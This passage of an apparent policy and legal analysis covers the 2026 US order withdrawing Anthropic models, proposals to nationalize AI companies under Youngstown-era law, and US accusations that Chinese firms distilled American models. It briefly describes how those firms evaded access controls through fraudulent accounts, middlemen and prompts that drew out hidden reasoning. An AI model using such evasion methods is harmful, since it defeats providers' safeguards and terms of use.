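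But a license requirement matters because companies can be penalized for operating without a license. After June, a developer that ignored the framework had to expect that the government might force it to withdraw its product within hours, under threat of prosecution. For a company with hundreds of millions of users, that is close to a licensing system. It lacks the main advantage of one, which is that a company that meets the published conditions can normally count on getting a license. Anthropic had submitted to testing and, by its own account, received approval, but it still lost its product three days after launch.

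The uncertainty continued into the autumn. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that similar restrictions could come again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it and whether developers could share covered models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

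### Allies and China

American allies lost access along with everyone else. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later. Some allied governments had been relying on Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that "it is never a good idea to have one option". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, who wrote that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight".

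The same article contrasts the order with a memorandum Trump had signed on June 5, which required that no company be able to switch off or degrade an AI system that American national security staff depend on. A week later, his government made Anthropic do this to US allies.

At the G7 summit in France in mid-June, governments discussed a scheme that would give trusted countries access to the most advanced models. Few of these governments can replace American suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the US and China account for about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. They conclude that most states can control how they run models but cannot afford to train their own at the leaders' pace. They recommend that these states negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models, which anyone can download, as a reserve.

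Those models increasingly come from China. On July 16 Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by July 27. In a British and American government test on a simulated company network, it broke all the way through once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. A country using Kimi K3 would have a weaker model, but one that Washington could not turn off. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that Chinese models would make an attractive backup for some purposes, but that no country was close enough to the United States in chips and data centers to make the Trump administration reconsider. Moonshot must have begun work on Kimi K3 well before June, so its release does not show how China reacted to the order.

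It is harder to tell how Beijing interpreted the episode, but officials in Washington gave it grounds for suspicion. One told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were hardened, perhaps for a few weeks. Meanwhile, Anthropic engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. A Chinese analyst who had suspected since April that Washington was keeping Mythos as a weapon could see both reports as confirmation.

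The order also makes later releases look more like they have government approval. American testers now expect to examine an advanced model before the public gets it, and the government has shown that it will remove one it dislikes. If a developer releases a model that frightens Chinese officials, they have grounds to assume that the US government saw it first and allowed its release. That assumption could be wrong because the framework is voluntary, but they cannot check because it is also secret.

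### Fast to stop, hard to predict

The government learned about the jailbreak two days after the release and had both models offline about a day later. By comparison, the Pentagon took almost eight months after Kahl's call to Musk to announce a Starlink contract. Commerce could move quickly because a single department could act by private letter, and because Anthropic complied before any court had considered whether the order was lawful. The models also ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Commerce could not have recalled the weights by letter if Anthropic had published them.

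Because of the shortcuts that made the order fast, nobody could say when it would end. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access and who in the administration would decide. His letter of June 26 mentioned "appropriate safeguards" but did not define them. In a confrontation with China, Washington could offer to take a feared model off the market the same day, but Beijing would know that the commerce secretary could restore it just as quickly.

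If Beijing demanded an end to training, the US government could not use the export rules to stop it entirely. The rules govern the transfer of technology to foreigners, and an American team training a model in an American data center makes no such transfer. Lutnick could use them to bar Anthropic's foreign researchers from training models, but he would need some other authority to stop their American colleagues.

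## Proposals to nationalize American AI companies

If the US government owned an AI company, it could stop or redirect the company's training, which the export order of June 2026 did not do. American politicians and writers have proposed measures ranging from a 5% public shareholding to a complete takeover. Some want the state to control a dangerous technology, some want the public to share in the profits, and some are worried about jobs. A Supreme Court decision from 1952 would be an obstacle for a president who seized a company without waiting for Congress.

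### Truman and the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike. President Harry Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger national defense, since almost all weapons contain steel. A few hours before the strike was to begin, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer did so immediately and told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the United States.

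The companies obeyed under protest and sued. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, the government argued that the Constitution itself gave the president the power to make the seizure, and did not claim that any statute authorized it. The Defense Production Act then included a procedure for taking property, but the government called it "much too cumbersome" for the emergency.

A federal judge rejected that argument on April 30, and an appeals court suspended the ruling the same day. On June 2 the Supreme Court decided against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that the Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress alone, in good times and bad.

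Truman lost, but his government held the mills for most of the 55 days between his order and the decision. Courts can still move at about that speed. The steel companies won their first ruling after 22 days, and Anthropic won its first against the Pentagon 17 days after suing. The steel companies got back roughly what they had lost, but an AI company might not, because officials could copy its model weights and learn how it trains its models before a court returned its offices and computers.

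### What Congress has allowed

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but gave his own reasons, and later courts have treated his opinion as the standard test of presidential power. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, sorted cases by what Congress had done:

- **Congress has authorized the act.** The president's power is at its greatest, and anyone who challenges the act will probably lose.
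- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends more on events than on legal theory.
- **Congress has expressed or implied that it does not want the act.** The president's power is at its lowest, and a court can uphold the act only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the category where presidential power is weakest because Congress had provided other ways to take property. The government could seize a plant that failed to carry out compulsory government orders. It could also condemn facilities, even for temporary use, under eminent domain, the power to take property for public use in return for payment. A third procedure applied when the aim was to protect the general economy. Truman had used none of them, and in 1947 Congress had refused to allow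 emergency seizures in labor disputes.

If a president seized OpenAI today without a statute, government lawyers would argue that the case fell in the twilight zone, because Congress has never decided who may own the most advanced AI. They could also quote Jackson, who wanted to give the president the widest latitude in commanding force "against the outside world". That description fits a confrontation with China better than it fits a wage dispute.

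OpenAI would answer that Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to take property expire in 1953 and left narrower procedures in place. Jackson also rejected the idea that the military, without legal authority, may seize property because it is "important or even essential" to the armed forces. OpenAI's answer looks stronger, since the government's main reason for taking an AI company would be its importance to national defense. But the government might be willing to lose in court after holding the company for two months.

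The Selective Service Act of 1948 gave the government power to seize a plant for refusing a compulsory order, and a version of that power is still in force. It covers goods for the armed forces and applies only after a company has refused or failed to deliver, so a company that obeyed would keep its business. The law was written for plants, mines and other facilities, which describes a data center better than a file of model weights. Taking Anthropic's property by eminent domain would have a similar limit, because Anthropic gets computing power from Amazon and the government would still need Amazon's machines.

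A lawful takeover of a whole AI developer would therefore probably need a new act of Congress. The process can be quick. In the summer of 2008, Congress created a regulator with the power to take control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the regulator used that power less than six weeks after the law took effect. But Congress had been debating the two companies for years, and they needed the government's money.

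### The price

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts usually measure it by market value, meaning what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller at the time. For OpenAI, that could be around $850 billion, the valuation given in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). The government can take possession before paying, but Congress would eventually have to approve the money.

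Returning the company after the crisis would cost the government less, but it would still have to pay compensation. During the Second World War, the US Army took over a laundry in Omaha. The Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that the owner could claim compensation for lost customers as well as for the use of the building and machines. An AI company whose customers had switched to a competitor during a takeover could make the same claim.

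Valuing a company that seemed close to runaway self-improvement would be much harder. Some investors might expect it to dominate the world economy, while others might think its best model too dangerous to sell. Courts try to disregard the effect of the government's own plans on the price, but fear of intervention might have affected the shares for years. The dispute over the price could continue long after the crisis ended.

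If the seizure was unlawful, the owners might not be able to recover their losses. In 1952 the government argued that the courts should not stop Truman because the companies could claim full compensation later. The Supreme Court replied that earlier cases cast doubt on their right to that compensation. A judge who shared that doubt would have more reason to block a takeover early.

### Takeover for security

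In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would be running its own project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He compared it with the Manhattan Project and reasoned that a government would not leave a few startups in charge of a technology that could decide wars. No such project was publicly known by early December 2026, though his dates had not yet passed.

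The closest Congress has come to nationalizing AI companies is a bill that would only have the government study the idea. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would set up a Department of Energy program to test the most advanced models. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the program would also propose ways of "preventing or managing" it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the two senators see planning for extreme scenarios as a strength of the bill.

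Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, included a similar program in a draft bill of nearly 300 pages in March 2026. Her office's press release, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the testing but does not mention nationalization. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objects to the draft bill's study of nationalization, and even more to a rule that would bar developers from releasing their models unless they hand over their code, training data and model weights on request.

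That rule would do more than the study to give the government possession of AI systems. The Department of Energy could get a working copy of every leading American system without owning any company. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has the same rule, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for breaking it.

Keeping AI companies' model weights at the Department of Energy would also give foreign spies one place to look for them. The Foundation for American Innovation counts 159 successful intrusions at the department between 2010 and 2014. In July 2025 foreign hackers broke into a site that makes most of the non-nuclear parts for American nuclear weapons. If Chinese agents stole a company's weights from the department, nationalizing the company afterward would not get them back.

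### Shares for the public

Proposals for public shareholdings are motivated by a different concern. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on June 18, 2026, two weeks after announcing it. In his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he argues that the public should own half of AI because it rests on humanity's collective knowledge. He also lists threats to jobs, privacy and mental health, and wants Americans to be able to "slow it down".

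Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI would pay a one-time tax in new shares. Each company would issue as many new shares as it already had and give them to a public fund, which would then own half the company. The company would pay no cash, but every existing owner's percentage would halve, so a founder with 10% would be left with 5%. A company like Google would first have to separate its AI business from the rest.

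Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5% of its value each year, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. He calls the measure a tax, and the government does not owe compensation for a tax. The companies would surely argue in court that taking half their shares is a seizure of property rather than a tax.

A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose directors. The president would nominate the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. If the courts upheld that protection, the president could not order the commission to stop a training run during a crisis. A foreign government would probably assume the president had that power if it knew only that the American state owned half of OpenAI.

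The commission might also have trouble slowing the industry as a whole. The bill forbids it from using its votes in ways that coordinate the competitive conduct of rival companies, and voting for a simultaneous halt at OpenAI and Anthropic could break that rule. A halt would also reduce the value of the public's shares. If AI companies lost a third of their value, the fund would lose more than $2 trillion, along with part of the money for its annual payments.

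Sanders and Casar have a separate proposal for stopping dangerous work. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit anyone from developing superintelligence and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. It would not require state ownership.

President Trump described his version as a way to make Americans partners in the AI revolution. On June 5 he said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). By the Cato Institute's estimate, his administration already held stakes in roughly 20 companies, including the chipmaker Intel. Stan found no legal mechanism for the AI plan. More than two weeks later, Trump was still exploring it (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

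OpenAI's Sam Altman had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials before Sanders announced his bill. By July OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5%, according to a Financial Times report summarized in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to do the same (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, 2026). At a valuation of $850 billion, OpenAI's 5% would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American. A 5% stake would not normally give the government control, but the government would lose money whenever it held back an OpenAI model.

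Both versions have opponents. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could bring Chinese-style social control to the United States. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* argues that every major technological revolution produces calls for far-reaching political control, always for the same reasons.

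In August, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government should take over the two companies if investors give up on them. They note that models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while Chinese and open-source competitors give similar ones away. Under their proposal, the government could turn the companies' research into national laboratories and run their computers like a public utility. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers would receive civil-service pay.

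A failing company would be cheap, and its owners might welcome a buyer. But the company at the center of an AI crisis would probably have the most powerful model, and its investors would be unlikely to have given up on it. Schneier and Sanders also want AI developers to stop pursuing human-level AI, whereas Aschenbrenner expected a government project to pursue it faster.

Some writers combine the motives. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 30), Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it while people's jobs and freedom are at stake. These motives could conflict in a crisis, because a government might want to slow a nationalized company's research to protect jobs but speed it up if it feared China.

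### Control without ownership

Soft nationalization means growing state control through contracts, rules and pressure, without a change of owner. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) predicts that this will continue and calls outright seizure unlikely except after a crisis. The government mainly wants to know what companies are building, influence who can use it and get the best models for its own agencies. It can do all of this while private investors keep paying for the research.

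The article describes control as growing in stages. The examples below come partly from the article and partly from other events of 2026.

| Stage | What the government gains | American examples |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Knowledge of models, large data centers and incidents | Voluntary tests by the Commerce Department's AI center |
| Conditional permission | A say over who may use a model and when | The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI's limited first release of GPT-5.6 |
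| Operational integration | Models and computing power that serve the state directly | The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos |
| Hard nationalization | Ownership or full operating control | None |

The stages overlap in practice. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos before the government had settled how to decide which models the public could have. The Cairo Review expects further control to come more from improvised responses to crises than from legislation. It also notes that Amazon's warning about Fable 5 gave a cloud provider influence over another company's release. A government could use this influence by pressuring a few cloud companies, without owning the developers that rent their machines.

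Outright government ownership would bring disputes about compensation, liability, intellectual property and competition law. At Google, it would also mean separating AI research from the company's search, advertising and cloud businesses, which all use it.

The Cairo Review names four shocks that could push Washington further. A model might cross a widely recognized threshold, for example in cyberattacks or AI research. The government might discover a major advance too late, or be unable to evaluate it independently. The armed forces might come to depend so heavily on a company's models that they demand guaranteed access. Finally, China might make a breakthrough or appear to threaten the American lead by combining its best models with its military.

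The United States has already had mild versions of some of the events that might prompt nationalization. Mythos Preview crossed a threshold in hacking, and the Pentagon found Claude useful enough to give itself six months to replace it. The government responded with threats, bans and export controls, but it did not take over Anthropic. That supports the prediction that it will try lesser measures before nationalizing. It is little evidence of how the government would react to a sudden Chinese breakthrough, which has not happened.

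Measures short of nationalization give the government influence over releases and access for its own agencies, but so far they have done little about training and internal use, which a frightened rival state would care about most. Inspectors stationed inside AI companies, like those at nuclear plants, could tell the government what was happening there, and a new law could let officials halt it. Neither requires the government to own the company, so even this weakness is a poor argument for nationalization.

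### What a takeover could break

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on several years of technical work at a frontier developer to argue that AI companies, unlike steel mills, would not keep most of their value under a new owner, because they have no reliable formula for the next model. Much of the knowledge at each company is held by a small number of researchers, who decide under pressure which experiments to trust. The government cannot seize their judgment along with the computers and documents.

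These researchers can also leave. California does not enforce agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor, and many of the most important researchers are already rich. Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with enormous pay packages, but by early 2026 it had not caught up with the best American companies. jhallard concludes that a team's success depends on how its particular members work together, and that a new owner can easily disrupt this.

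jhallard imagines a government that forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals. Employees stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. A few senior safety researchers resign, and the company reorganizes around the gaps. Investors see a political risk and offer less money, so the company can no longer afford the computing power it has promised to buy. The government rescues it in return for seats on the board, and adds reporting rules and security clearances that slow it further. In the end the state controls a company that has fallen behind its competitors.

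The losses would be worse because some foreign researchers, many of whom work on visas, could not get a clearance for secret projects. The June order, which cut off Anthropic's own foreign staff, showed how quickly a researcher's nationality can matter.

The scenario is plausible, but jhallard invented its details, and recent events contradict part of it. After the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's annualized revenue approached $47 billion in May 2026, according to Lichtenberg, and the company was heading for its first profitable quarter. The public fight with the government evidently did not drive away most customers. But by then the courts had blocked much of the government's action, and officials had never directed Anthropic's research, so a takeover could frighten employees and investors much more.

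jhallard also gives the best reply to the main objection. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and the better they succeed, the fewer people they will need. A company that relies on 200 irreplaceable researchers can fall apart under pressure. If 15 executives supervise mostly automated research, officials can deal with them much as they deal with the heads of defense contractors. Nobody knows how far this will go, and the last 50 people might become more valuable than ever. A patient government might still find a takeover easier each year.

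This reply matters especially during runaway self-improvement, the crisis that rivals fear. Employees who resigned then would take less of the company's ability with them, so the government would be most able to take over the company and keep it running when rivals most feared that it would.

A takeover also need not change much for the staff at first. Truman's order left the steel companies' managers in place and let the companies keep paying dividends. An AI company under temporary federal control could likewise keep its leaders, salaries and projects. Some researchers might prefer to work for the public. Schneier and Sanders suggest that a takeover would return OpenAI and Anthropic to their founding missions, but they would cut pay to test the staff's loyalty to those missions.

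Most of these objections assume that the government wants the company to stay ahead. If it wants research to stop, slowing the company down is not a drawback, but people who leave might continue the work elsewhere. A researcher who resigned from a halted company in San Francisco could join a competitor the following week or go home to another country. For a pause to work, the government would also have to stop the other American developers and persuade some of their best people to remain idle.

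### A takeover during a crisis

Officials could take legal possession of an AI company within hours, as Truman and Sawyer did with the steel mills in one evening. Practical control would take longer. Officials would have to find every copy of the model weights, learn who could start a training run, and change the passwords without locking out the people who keep the systems safe. They would also need specialists who could tell whether thousands of chips were running existing models for customers or training a new one.

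The company's executives and engineers could do most of this in a day if they cooperated, but in that case an order to stop would work just as well. If they refused, the government would need outside experts with the right clearances, which are slow to obtain (Anthropic's took 18 months).

The legal fight would probably outlast the confrontation. OpenAI's published figures suggested that it could reach its next major level of ability in five to six months. A case as fast as the steel companies' would take about a third of that time. For most of the case, the rival would not know whether the government would keep the company.

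China would interpret a takeover of American AI companies in light of what else the US government could have done. Ordering the companies to stop their research would be faster and cost less than taking them over, and it would leave their staff in place. Full control is most useful to a government that wants to run the research itself, so a Chinese analyst would have good reason to suspect mobilization.

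A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong that suspicion could become. Suppose the analyst initially thought Washington equally likely to want restraint or mobilization, and that a mobilizing government would choose a takeover 40% of the time and a restraining one only 10% of the time. After seeing a takeover, the analyst should put the chance of mobilization at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. With other numbers, a takeover would still raise the estimate as long as mobilizing governments were more likely than restraining ones to choose it.

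A president might seize an AI company for the innocent reason that he had no better way to halt its work. The export rules cannot stop an American team from training a model in the United States, and no other statute clearly lets the president stop it. Beijing would recognize this motive only if it knew about this gap in American law and believed that the president cared about it. History would suggest a different motive, since Truman seized the steel mills to keep them producing and the Manhattan Project built a bomb.

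Visible signs would not reveal which plan was under way, because under either one soldiers might guard the data centers, foreign employees might lose access and researchers might stop publishing. Nationalization would be the closest possible tie between the government and an AI company, and the Cairo Review warns that Beijing will take every such tie as evidence of containment if Washington treats advanced AI only as an asset to deny to China.

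A takeover would make clear whom Beijing should hold responsible, and the president could make promises about the company's research that he could not make if the company were private. Both governments would also have less reason to worry that a chief executive might upset an agreement. But the president could no longer blame the company if training continued, and his promises would not cover American developers that were still private.

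To make restraint believable, Washington would have to take a further step that a government planning to race would not accept. It could shut down the training computers and let Chinese inspectors watch, or rent the machines out under long contracts. Congress could also ban the company from training models for a fixed period. Beijing could read that law, and the president could not repeal it alone. A presidential seizure would be much faster, but the president could change the company's orders the next day.

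## Accusations of model copying and China's hold over its AI companies

As long as AI companies stay private, a rival government has to work out who is responsible for what they do. In 2026, American officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, and had to decide whether to blame the companies or the Chinese state.

### From "foreign entities" to "China"

A company can distill a competitor's model by opening accounts, sending the model millions of questions, saving the answers and training its own model to give similar ones. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers reach it through middlemen. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges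 with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 per account, which a busy ordinary customer might also produce. One network of middlemen ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and mainly sought to copy Claude's skill at programming and using software tools. DeepSeek used Claude partly to score its own model's answers during training.

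On April 23 Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, took up the complaint in a memo to federal agencies. Asia Times reported that he blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China" for deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to extract the abilities of American models. Defense One (2026) noted that he named no companies in the memo, and he did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering the campaigns.

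Others soon dropped that distinction and treated the accusation against unnamed organizations as one against China. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* referred to "China-backed actors". At a briefing in Beijing the next day, a Bloomberg reporter asked about the White House having "accused China" of stealing, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript. The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded on China's behalf. He called the claims "utterly groundless" and objected to them as a smear on China's achievements in AI, according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026).

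In a cable of April 24, the State Department told American diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments and named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to a Reuters report carried by GMA News. The department also reportedly sent Beijing a formal message. In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction "PRC firms" that conducted distillation campaigns, in a post quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

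On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) to the original three. The advisory listed the American models each company had used, with 18 for Moonshot alone, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. It also described how companies spread requests across many providers and how some prompts got a model to reveal its hidden reasoning.

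The agencies wrote only that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies alleged awareness rather than direction, and hedged even that. American intelligence analysts normally use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 percent. If the agencies followed that convention, they saw a 20 to 45 percent chance that Beijing did not know.

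CyberScoop reports that the agencies saw distillation as a critical part of China's industrial policy. But in the sentence it quotes, the agencies called distillation the core of "their AI development strategy", where "their" refers to the companies.

The campaigns resembled one another, but Chinese developers could have arrived at similar methods without instructions, because they all faced the same restrictions and could all buy access from the same grey market of middlemen. Evidence that officials had assigned different American models to different companies, or had made the companies share the models' answers, would be a better sign of a central plan than this resemblance. The public accounts of the advisory contain no such evidence.

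### What Beijing answered

A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said on July 27 that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

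The ministry's best factual argument in July was that Chinese models had followed the leading American ones too quickly to depend on copying them. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days, because the Commerce Department's order had kept it offline for most of June. Moonshot could hardly have built a whole model from Fable's answers in that time. But it could have used them in the last stage of training, and most of the 17 other models on the agencies' list had been available for longer.

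Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gives the fullest Chinese reply. It argues that developers everywhere train their models on the output of stronger ones, and cites Alpaca and Vicuna, two models that American universities built with data from OpenAI's GPT models. It also accuses Washington of a double standard, because the American company behind the programming tool Cursor built its model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and admitted this only after developers found out. Anthropic itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books.

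The Fudan analysis is right that distillation is a common technique, but its comparison with Cursor is weak. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K2.5 for others to use, whereas Anthropic had tried to block the accused companies' access. The analysis mentions the fraudulent accounts but doesn't answer the accusation about them. The Foreign Ministry didn't answer it either when it replied to the advisory by crediting China's self-reliance, as The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* observes.

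The Fudan analysis also argues that copying answers cannot replace real innovation, citing DeepSeek's more efficient model designs, which a competitor could not learn from a chatbot's replies. Events in November both supported and weakened this argument. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. If the article's anonymous source is right, Z.AI had been relying on answers from American models. But the company also released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that it says matches models about three times as large, so it could have been both copying and innovating.

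The claim that no evidence exists is harder to defend. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. Such documents can establish that Chinese organizations distill American models, but more evidence would be needed to establish who decided that they should.

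### When a company's act counts as a state's

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules of state responsibility in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as binding custom. A state is responsible for an act only if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Four of the articles matter most for attributing a company's conduct to a state.

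Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries, courts and armed forces. Anything they do in their official capacity is an act of the state, even if they exceed their orders. Some distillation probably meets this test. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that military researchers had used outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If the researchers worked for the People's Liberation Army and did this as part of their jobs, the distillation was China's act even if no leader knew about it. Moonshot and DeepSeek are not state organs. The army's later purchase of systems built on DeepSeek's models would not change that, because buying a product does not make the customer responsible for how the seller developed it.

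Under Article 5, a state is responsible for the acts of a private body that its law has empowered to exercise governmental authority, such as a company that runs a prison. A Chinese internet company might meet this test when it enforces censorship rules. Collecting training data from Claude is ordinary commercial work, so Article 5 does not cover it.

Article 8 attributes a private act to a state if the state instructed, directed or controlled it. The International Court of Justice interpreted control narrowly in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the court would not attribute the rebels' abuses to it without proof that it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. In the *Tadić* case (1999), the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test of "overall control",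 which a state met if it supported an organized armed group and helped to plan the group's general military activity. The International Court of Justice rejected that test for state responsibility in its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia.

The advisory falls far short of showing effective control, since a government can know about a company's campaign without running it. Under the overall-control test, Washington could point to China's national AI plans and its subsidies for computing. But the tribunal designed this test for armed groups, and most governments with an industrial policy support companies without planning how those companies get their data.

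Article 11 applies when a state acknowledges a private act afterward and adopts it as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. The International Court of Justice held in 1980 that this had turned the occupation into an act of the state. Chinese officials, by contrast, deny the alleged campaigns and defend only distillation in general. Praising Kimi K3 as a Chinese achievement doesn't amount to adopting everything Moonshot did to build it.

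A state can also break the law by failing to prevent harm it did not cause. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships. Britain could not prove that Albania had laid the mines, but the court concluded that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships.

This duty best fits an accusation of "awareness", especially after the State Department's message in April. But it protects the rights of other states, while the companies' most obvious offense was breaking Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms of use. Governments also disagree about how far the duty applies online. In 2015 a UN group of government experts recorded it only as a voluntary norm for cyberspace.

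In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made a more specific political commitment that neither government would conduct or "knowingly support" cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. American officials could argue that tolerating the fraudulent accounts amounts to support. Chinese officials could answer that it does not, and that nobody has established that a model's answers are its maker's intellectual property.

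The public evidence therefore supports attributing some military research to China, but not the companies' campaigns. Washington can act against the companies without that attribution. The Commerce Department can restrict exports to a foreign company by putting it on the Entity List if there is "reasonable cause to believe" that the company threatens American security or foreign policy interests. It listed Zhipu in January 2025. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a House bill that would create a public list of companies that extract American models' abilities and let the president block their property. The bill would also require officials to document any material help from foreign governments, and the public record still lacks such documentation.

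Punishing only the company could keep a dispute smaller, but Beijing might not accept that a penalty on DeepSeek was aimed only at DeepSeek, since it has threatened countermeasures against any action to suppress Chinese AI companies. So far, diplomacy seems to have influenced US decisions more than evidence has. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, reports that the White House did not blacklist DeepSeek because it wanted to avoid inflaming tensions with Beijing. By mid-October, the US government had blacklisted no company over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

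### How Beijing steers companies it does not own

The Chinese government has many ways to influence a private AI developer, and most of them are quieter than a takeover.

Beijing controls access to the domestic market. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator, which can delay a launch or demand changes. But the rules exempt companies that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese developer could therefore run a powerful model internally for months without filing anything under these rules. Beijing may know little more about this work than Washington does.

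Officials also have a hold over AI companies through computing power. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told China's largest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Officials wanted less dependence on American suppliers. A month earlier, the paper had reported that they had encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips, and that the resulting technical problems delayed its next model.

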